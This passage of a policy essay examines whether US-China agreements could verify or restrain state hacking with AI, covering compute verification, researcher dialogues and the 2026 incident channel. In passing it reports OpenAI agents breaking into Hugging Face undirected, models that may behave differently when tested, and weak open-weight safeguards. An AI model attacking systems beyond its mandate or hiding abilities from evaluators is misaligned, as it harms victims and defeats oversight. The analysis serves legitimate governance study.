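Most proposals for verifying compliance with AI rules cover training large models or running them on a huge scale, because both need chips and electricity that outsiders can find. The most systematic, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six layers of checks. A state would declare what its large computing clusters were doing, and verifiers would confirm that the declarations were true and complete.

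The first layer is the chips, which could log what they run. A feature called Confidential Computing could also let a checker test another country's model and learn only whether it passed. This layer would reveal the most about hacking, because the logs could show which model was running and what it produced. But both sides would have to trust the chips, and most of the best ones come from an American company. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. One of them, a tamper-resistant meter on the chip, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

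Another option is a network tap, a device that both sides have examined and that records the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar device at the edge of a cluster. It would store a digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. This would expose secret work, but it would not show whether the declared work was allowed. For example, an operator could truthfully declare "software testing" even if the software belonged to somebody else.

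The third layer is sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this approach with measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip. Such readings may help to distinguish training a model from everyday use, but they are unlikely to distinguish hacking from programming, because in both cases a trained model is reading and writing text.

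The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, which all rely on people. Governments could start on these at once. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying an American scheme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A single contractor, Edward Snowden, disclosed NSA secrets. But a hacking unit can be small and carefully chosen, so a checker could not count on anyone coming forward. That leaves intelligence agencies, which already look for foreign hackers without any agreement.

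These layers would miss hacking mainly because it uses too few chips. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. If each copy of a model needs one chip, as in the earlier estimate, a thousand automated hackers would fall below that limit even if they ran all year. Baker and colleagues think that only the chips' own logs and the network taps might detect such small uses, and that small uses could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Scher considers even smaller clusters. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than the equivalent of eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

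Hackers don't always need a large model either. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) found that a very small model could detect planted software flaws when it worked inside a system people had built for the purpose. Such a system would not need a large computing cluster.

An AI treaty could work exactly as intended and still not restrict hacking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training and preserve access to current AI. Its checks would distinguish forbidden training from permitted use, and a spy agency's hacking with an existing model would count as permitted use.

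Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, even with better sensors, a checker often could not tell attack from defence by reading what the model was asked. The checker would also need to know who was asking and who owned the target. Companies that screen their customers' requests have the same problem.

Harack and colleagues are nevertheless fairly hopeful about rules for data centres. They considered these impossible to verify in 2025 but verifiable after five years of serious work. Operators could keep encrypted records of everything their models do, and checkers could choose random samples after the operators had committed to the records. If checkers read 1% of sessions and could recognise hacking, they would have about a 22% chance of catching at least one of 25 hacking sessions, roughly the threshold in the model's first example.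 This could work for companies that sell access to models. For example, a government could confirm that a foreign company lets only vetted customers use its model for hacking.

Verification would be far harder to apply to the intelligence agencies that worry both governments. Harack and colleagues describe ways for armed forces to prove compliance while revealing nothing else, but these depend on trusted hardware that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often make up for immature technology. For hacking, that would mean letting Chinese inspectors into the NSA's data centres and American inspectors into those of the Ministry of State Security.

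### Which promises could anyone check?

Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing how states use technologies like AI, because limits on possessing them are so hard to verify. Others reach the same conclusion about hacking. In Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?*, the researcher Helene Pleil, who reviewed the literature and interviewed experts, says that "the focus must be on banning certain actions". The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* favours rules about behaviour and outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe admit that, under this approach, other states can respond only after the damage is done.

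The table compares five promises that governments might make.

| Promise | What outsiders could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No AI attacks on hospitals or power grids | The damage, and often who caused it | Whether the attacker used AI, and hidden access that has not yet caused damage |
| A human approves each operation | Almost nothing | Whether anyone approved it, or understood what they were approving |
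| Safeguards before releasing open weights | The released model itself | What users do to the model afterwards |
| Shared evaluations | Test results for the models each side submits | Secret models, and models that hide their abilities |
| Notice of incidents | Reports, compared with what victims find | Incidents that no victim notices |

The promise about hospitals and power grids would be easier to check if it left out the word "AI", because an attacker could no longer use the extra excuse that people did the work. The UN norm on critical infrastructure already covers such attacks by any method, so a new promise would mainly add a clearer list of targets and perhaps a stated consequence for breaking it.

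Requiring human approval for attacks is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The GTG-1002 campaign would probably have complied, since its operators approved the attacks, though after only a few minutes' reading. A victim cannot see who gave the orders, and a government accused of a violation could write an approval record afterwards. The rule might still be worth adopting at home, because it would make officials answerable to their own superiors.

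Safeguards on open weights are the easiest to check because anyone can download the model and test it, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. But the safeguards are weak, as AISI's testers found, and Harack and colleagues explain that users need little computing power to alter a model. Governments could instead promise that their companies will delay releasing the weights of any model above a certain level of hacking skill. Breaches would be just as easy to detect, and the delay would give defenders time. The strongest open models are Chinese, though, so China would give up more than the United States and would expect something in return.

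Shared evaluations have support in China. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes testing models before release for dangerous abilities, including writing attack code, and keeping tamper-evident records of what they do afterwards. Dong objects that American institutions currently set the standards for American products and decide who gets access. Dong argues that China and the United States should design the checks together and should not wait until they trust each other, since Cold War inspections existed because the superpowers lacked that trust.

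A shared test covers only the models that each government chooses to submit, and Dong acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A good hacking test also shows the other side what the testers know about hacking. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has an institution with clear authority to evaluate frontier models, so it is uncertain who would sign the results. Staffing would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies.

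The United States and China could begin by exchanging methods instead of results. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that American and Soviet experts worked together on techniques for checking compliance with arms treaties, and suggests that American and Chinese experts compare ways of testing whether models help with biological or chemical weapons. These methods are probably easier to share than hacking tests, because neither government wants anyone to have those weapons.

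A duty to report incidents, like the notification system some officials have proposed, would be hard to enforce. Anthropic's test incidents showed that victims may notice nothing until somebody tells them, so a government that kept quiet could often get away with it. But it would also gain little by hiding an accident, so the duty would need little checking. If hiding an accident were worth a fifth of what the agreement brings in each period, a 2% chance of detection would be enough in the model when *d* is 0.9. When *d* is 0.5, a 20% chance would be enough, whereas no amount of checking could protect the agreement that is more tempting to break.

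## Can researchers talking to researchers restrain states?

If outsiders can't check a promise, a government will keep it only as long as it wants to. Huang hopes that talks between American and Chinese researchers will help, and they could if they changed what the two governments want. The researchers would first have to agree about a danger. Each group would then have to persuade its own leaders, who would have to give orders that their armies and spy agencies obey. The talks can directly achieve only the first of these steps. The rest happens inside governments, where few AI researchers have any power.

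The American political scientist Peter Haas made the standard case for expert influence in 1992. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who agree on what causes a problem, how to judge evidence about it and what governments should do. Haas argued that leaders listen to such experts most when unsure what is going on, and that the experts' influence lasts if they get jobs in government.

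Haas's best-known evidence came from the Mediterranean. In 1976 the countries around it agreed to reduce pollution of the sea, although some of them were enemies and Algeria's leaders had suspected that environmental rules would keep poor countries from industrialising. Haas found that governments whose ministries had taken in ecologists, including Algeria's, later supported the agreement most strongly. But a government that already wanted cleaner water would be more likely to hire ecologists, which weakens this evidence. The scientists were also telling each government about its own interests, because a country that pollutes the Mediterranean spoils its own beaches. A spy agency that breaks into a foreign ministry does not harm its own country in this way.

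AI researchers only partly fit Haas's definition. They largely agree that frontier models can hack but disagree about what to do. Some want to delay the release of powerful open-weight models, while Huang and Hugging Face's Clem Delangue think defenders need them.

### Pugwash and missile defence

Scientists who want more contact over AI often point to the Cold War. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed by Chinese and Western researchers in Beijing, credits coordination between scientists and governments with helping to avert nuclear catastrophe. The best example of such coordination is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's missiles.

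The Pugwash conferences gave American and Soviet physicists a place to discuss arms control. They began in 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. At a 1964 Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences were dangerous. A country that can shoot down incoming missiles may think it can strike first and survive the retaliation, so its rival builds more missiles to get through.

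Most of the Soviet scientists and their leaders were unconvinced at first. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, put the argument to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. A year later Moscow agreed to negotiate. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that the meetings helped to change Soviet policy because Soviet scientists took the argument home. Several of them had senior posts in the Academy of Sciences and could reach the leadership.

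Moscow had other reasons to change its mind. Its defences around the capital worked poorly, and it risked losing a technological race with the United States. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and was not part of Pugwash, also urged the leadership in 1967 to accept limits, so Soviet scientists could reach this conclusion without foreign colleagues. The meetings probably brought agreement sooner, on a question where restraint suited both governments and satellites could check compliance. They did not stop the arms race, and during the 1970s both sides multiplied the warheads on their missiles, which the treaty did not limit.

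### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In April 1972, a month before the missile treaty, the same two governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Much of it was hidden in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines.

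Soviet scientists kept attending international meetings throughout the weapons programme. Most of them probably knew nothing about it, and those who did could not talk about it. Soviet leaders did receive expert advice, but some of it favoured weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an internationally respected biochemist, helped convince the government that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Haas's theory explains why leaders listen to experts, but the experts may not advise restraint.

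Contact between scientists also helped to spread a lie. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and repeated this to American colleagues. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the American government to give up its own biological weapons, found it plausible. In 1992 he took a team to Sverdlovsk, and two years later they published proof that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

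The West learned far more from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain during a work trip to France in 1989. Foreign travel helped expose the programme only because it gave him the chance to defect.

State hacking resembles this programme more than it resembles missile defence. A hacking unit is secret, easy to hide and useful to its government. Hacking is harder to conceal than germs in a freezer because victims sometimes notice an attack, but researchers at a conference are unlikely to be the first to hear about it.

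### What the present talks have produced on hacking

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. At least three sets of unofficial talks now bring together American and Chinese AI experts. These talks have produced more on hacking by criminals than on hacking by states.

The best-documented talks between researchers are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, which four scientists began in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Beijing statement of March 2024 set out five red lines. One ruled out any AI system that could autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials the day after agreeing on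 them, and the officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Later that year the group met in Venice and asked for a way to enforce the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers prove to their own national authorities that their models would not cross them.

The line on cyberattacks is strict because it covers what a model can do, even if the model never does it. Models have probably crossed it since. OpenAI's Astra models took over AISI's hardest simulated network without help, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face though nobody had directed them to. The Beijing statement did not define "serious" losses, so a company could still argue that its model has not crossed the line. Like any ban on hacking skill, the line also has the weakness that this skill grows as models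 get better at programming.

By their London meeting in April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the scientists had moved from proposing to forbid the ability to proposing limits on who could use it. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese announcement about preventing AI-driven attacks, includes the full English text of their statement. They warn that within a year people with very few resources will have some of states' hacking abilities. They ask governments and developers to agree on a level of hacking skill above which a model needs testing and perhaps a delay before release, and to put this into law. They also recommend giving vetted defenders early access and sharing signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders.

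The statement covers only the threat from "non-state actors" and makes no recommendations about governments' own hacking. That probably made it easier for scientists from rival countries to sign. The Chinese signatories did accept one recommendation against their country's commercial interest, since delays matter most for open-weight models and the strongest of these are Chinese. But signing gave them no power over Chinese companies. In June a Chinese company released the weights of GLM-5.2, one of the open models whose safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testers.

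The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Tech Policy Press credits it with helping to prepare the first official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the agreement was possible only because of years of such dialogue. He has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI himself, so he may overrate their effect. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each side already thought the restraint was a good idea and would have kept to it without the other. As with missile defence, experts helped two governments jointly state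 a position that suited them both.

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, says both countries worry about criminals and terrorists gaining the ability to hack with AI. Brookings also published a report this year on a common understanding of the risks from such groups. The dialogue has not publicly produced any limit on what the two governments' own hackers may do.

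Even less is public about the talks involving Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes exchanges with Tsinghua and major Chinese AI companies about the safety of frontier models, technical guardrails and "strategic stability", the aim of keeping rivals from going to war by accident. Because companies take part, these talks could reach the people who decide when to release a model. Neither the topics nor the participants' remarks show any result on hacking.

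DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a separate series of meetings whose members have close ties to both governments. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026), from a scientific exchange held in May, lists people from Huawei and Fudan University and a member of Japan's AI safety institute.

Unofficial talks have been most clearly useful for carrying messages. After Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cut off talks between the US and Chinese militaries. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, told KPBS that American officials used unofficial Track 2 meetings to float ideas about how to resume them. The two governments then negotiated officially, and Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the military talks. Officials on both sides already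 wanted an arrangement, and the experts gave them a way to explore it that either side could disown.

### Chinese laboratories test hacking skill too

Researchers can share methods by publishing, without meeting. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large Chinese research institute, publishes tests of what attackers could do with frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

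The laboratory separates the risk that a model makes a human hacker more effective from the risk that it carries out an attack by itself. To measure how much a model could help a person, the testers used puzzles from CyBench, a Stanford University benchmark in which the model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. Models that were better at general reasoning also tended to be better at hacking, which fits the evidence from Anthropic and AISI. The models solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or difficult analysis of finished programs. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at working out why an attempt had failed.

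The laboratory expanded its benchmark, PACEbench, to 32 simulated environments to test whether a model could attack on its own. It also tested defense by having one model attack a system and another repair it over many rounds, and reported that the repairs improved.

The laboratory stopped choosing models on 31 January 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, so its findings about the limits of AI hacking are out of date. Its methods are better evidence of common ground than its scores. Chinese testers use an American benchmark, make the same distinctions as Google's safety researchers and cite METR's estimates of how quickly models improve. An American tester could understand their results without a diplomatic agreement. The laboratory also tested American models without the US government's cooperation, just as AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 without the Chinese government's.

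Some of this work has a route into policy. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai laboratory and co-wrote the report, also leads a Chinese working group on technical standards for AI safety, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* reports that a Chinese standards body had already included the misuse of AI for cyberattacks in a draft list of future standards in January 2025. This is much like the process Haas described, in which experts work inside the institutions that write the rules. But the standards would apply to companies' products, not to the army or the Ministry of State Security.

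### Whom the researchers answer to

Xiao Qian, who helps lead the Tsinghua centre, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know most about the risks of frontier AI but governments have the power to act on them. The gap is wider for hacking, because intelligence agencies do not tell outside researchers what they are doing. A professor who opposes hacking power companies may never learn that a government unit has used their published work to do it.

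Some of the experts are close to the agencies that run state hackers. American analysts describe CICIR, one of the Chinese institutes that commented on AI around the Beijing summit in May, as part of the Ministry of State Security. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises a CICIR essay that cited Mythos as evidence that AI needs an effective system of governance. People at such an institute are more likely than most academics to be heard by those who run the hackers, but they are also less free to say things their employer dislikes, so foreigners cannot treat their views as independent.

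Chinese law further restricts what researchers can share. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work and to keep secret what they know of it. Chinese officials say foreigners exaggerate the law's reach. Still, a researcher asked to help with intelligence work has little chance of challenging the request in court and could not warn a foreign colleague.

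The 2021 rules on software flaws affect daily work more directly. They give companies two days to report flaws to the industry ministry, and they forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. So a Chinese researcher whose AI model finds a flaw in Windows may tell Microsoft but not an American researcher at a safety workshop. The rules could also hinder Track 2's own recommendations. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* calls for more exchange of information about incidents, including "technical vulnerabilities".

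Late in 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, and told the American foundation that maintains it. This was responsible by international standards, and it let the foundation prepare a patch. But China's industry ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Other researchers could see that reporting a flaw abroad might bring penalties at home.

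In 2018, Beijing stopped Chinese hackers from attending foreign contests where they had often won prizes for finding software flaws, and Chinese companies started a contest at home. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that American officials had concluded that China used that contest's winning iPhone exploit to spy on Uyghurs, a persecuted Muslim minority, before Apple patched the flaw.

American researchers have more freedom. No general law makes a private researcher report a new flaw to the government, although the authorities can order communications companies to assist with surveillance and keep quiet about it. But the government also keeps some flaws secret. Under its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an agency that finds or buys an unknown flaw submits it to officials from several departments, who decide whether to tell the maker. They consider how widely people use the product,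 how likely others are to discover the flaw and how much it would help American spies.

In 2017 the US government published its rules for deciding whether to disclose or keep the security flaws it knows about. The rules allow exceptions, for instance when an agency has promised a seller secrecy. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had kept after an earlier review, but did not publish how many it still held. Agencies that protect American networks have a say in the review, but foreign victims do not. Outsiders cannot see whether agencies that protect Chinese networks have a similar say in China. Neither American nor Chinese scientists at a Track 2 meeting can promise that the NSA or the Ministry of State Security will report a flaw.

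### What talks can give away

American critics worry that contact helps China catch up. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that an AI dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. For hacking, the risk depends largely on what the experts discuss. A general account of how to run a fair test gives away little. The test problems are more sensitive, because a developer can also use them to train a model to hack if a computer can check the answers. AISI can describe its results to Chinese colleagues without handing over the network it built.

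Participants can also use talks to ask for the technology. At a meeting that the Carnegie Endowment held in Singapore in April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff to give Beijing access to Mythos. Anthropic refused, and the request alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council, according to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*. The request was not official, but Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic* reports that American officials thought it probably had government backing.

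The request may have been defensive, since Chinese banks and hospitals use much of the same software as American ones and Project Glasswing had shut them out of the repairs. It could also have been an attempt to get a hacking tool, and Anthropic could not have told which, even if it had trusted the person asking. Anthropic broke no promise by refusing, and no technology leaked at the meeting, but the meeting made officials in Washington more suspicious of such contacts.

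Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) think that talks about AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably learns similar things about the United States. The country that is ahead has more know-how to lose, though an open society has already published much of what a visitor would learn.

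### A smaller claim for contact

Many who favour contact do not claim that researchers can control their governments. MacCarthy and Schonander, for example, propose an exchange of technical practice that involves no concessions. They cite Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls this "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a safety measure because it finds the measure useful, so neither has to trust the other to do the same. If China learns a better way to keep criminals from misusing its open models, Americans are safer even if Chinese spies carry on as before.

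Chinese experts propose similarly limited steps. Xiao considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests exchanging evaluation methods and running scenario exercises, jointly or in parallel. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include cyberattacks among the topics, but insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept rules for assessing risk that the United States had written alone. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology who took part in several unofficial meetings in China in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that participants speak more candidly in such meetings because they do not have to reach a public consensus.

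This is a good reply to the objection that researchers do not command spies, because technical exchange can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change what spies do. But accepting it means giving up most of what Huang told Patel dialogue would achieve. Xiao goes somewhat further, proposing voluntary "negative lists" of AI hacking that both governments consider unacceptable, but these too would depend on people who do not attend the workshops.

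Even modest contact between researchers depends on governments tolerating it. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they should not have to worry that taking part will make later travel harder. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration is less interested in these dialogues than its predecessors were, which makes it less likely that anyone in power will hear the advice. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in Track 2 talks for CSIS, said that such talks can buy time and prepare the ground but cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

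Contacts between researchers may be most useful after an accident. Xiao warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack and retaliate. After Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI needed four days to trace it to its own models. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have spent those days deciding whether the United States had attacked it. If an American diplomat had then blamed a runaway test, the explanation would have sounded like a routine denial. A Chinese engineer who knew how OpenAI ran such tests could at least have told the leadership that it was possible.

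## What have the US-China talks on AI produced so far?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a line for alerting each other to AI incidents. The agreement is the most concrete result of their official talks on AI, which began in 2024, but it does not require either government to reduce its hacking.

### Geneva and Peru

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and told their officials to continue the discussion. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls. Singer explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans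 had sent technical experts, while the Chinese had sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. The meeting ended without an agreement.

Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the agreement in their accounts of the meeting, but neither signed a binding text. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. He told the Los Angeles Times that the team did not seem very interested.

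### What Mythos changed

By May 2026 American officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel with Beijing, which the Los Angeles Times attributed to alarm in both capitals over Claude Mythos Preview. Sullivan said Washington's attitude had changed within weeks. Bessent was warning American banks that AI could be used to attack them on a large scale. Washington expected a Chinese model to match Mythos eventually, and according to a Reuters report in the Indian Express, American officials wanted to raise that prospect with China. In June Trump signed an order creating voluntary cyber security reviews of frontier models before release, but the government had not published the criteria when Reuters reported on the coming talks.

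Mythos made the administration willing to talk to China about AI, but not to slow American AI development. Even in May, an analyst at CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that formal talks with China on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers. On 20 November Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said the "best protection" against foreign AI was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026).

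Chinese attitudes changed too. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". In September 2026 China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework that treats loss of control as a core risk, a worry that Chinese delegates in Geneva had called academic.

### Three summits in 2026

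Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent had talked about a protocol on non-state actors, but the governments did not formalise anything at that point.

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier and his counterpart in trade talks, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that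 the talks had left out chip controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

It accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence" Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports nearly the same. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had already held their first session during that week's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

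Both governments announced the channel, so the evidence for it is stronger than for the White House's claim that the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". But the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

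In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the two sides' accounts differed. In the Chinese version, reported by Global Times (2026), Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026), from the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, found little new in that version and noted that Washington had not yet published its own. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but he did not say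 what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

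| Result | Who says so | What it asks of state hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Both governments | Nothing |
| Official AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | Both governments | Nothing |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Both governments | Nothing, though it could carry warnings about accidents |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent | Perhaps human approval of major military cyberattacks |
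| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump | Unknown |

The military rule comes closest to a limit on hacking, but Bessent described it in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Either version might apply if an army shut down a foreign power grid, but probably not if a spy copied a ministry's files. China's Ministry of State Security is also a civilian agency, so a military rule may not cover it.

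### The proposals on hacking

Under the notification proposal, each government would warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent wants the two sides to agree first on the leading dangers. His examples, quoted in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, were uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, including hackers. Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

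Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the system would need designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. He thinks it could work without trust, because both sides only have to accept that they are vulnerable. His argument is a good one for accidents, since neither government wants to retaliate over a mistake. But a government will not report an operation it ordered, and if the victim detects the operation, that government could use the system to claim it was an accident. To be believed, a government would probably also have to send evidence, such as the developer's records of what the model did.

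The warnings also can't be sent until developers discover an incident, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Developers of open-weight models may never discover one. If a gang in Cambodia uses a downloaded DeepSeek model to attack an American hospital, it is unclear what Beijing would be expected to report.

Beijing also has a poor record of answering crisis calls. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese army did not connect the call. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not get through in 1999 either, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It is unclear whether Beijing would answer an AI line more reliably.

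An unnamed source told Reuters that Washington had also suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The White House declined to comment, and the governments' September announcements did not mention the idea. American companies already close hackers' accounts and publish reports about them, so the proposal would add warnings between American and Chinese companies while an attack was still going on. This might catch criminals who move from one company's model to another's. It would do little about state hackers, because Chinese law would make it very hard for a Chinese laboratory to tell Anthropic that Chinese spies were using the laboratory's model.

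Joint work against non-state actors has the best prospects. Bessent wants to discuss how to keep them from getting hacking and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two police forces could build on their cooperation against online fraud, which Xi said in Shenzhen had already produced results.

Even here, officials would have to agree on who counts as non-state. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They might have been curious students, criminals or people who expected to sell their findings to the government. Beijing would welcome an American request for help in only some of those cases.

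### How Beijing sees it

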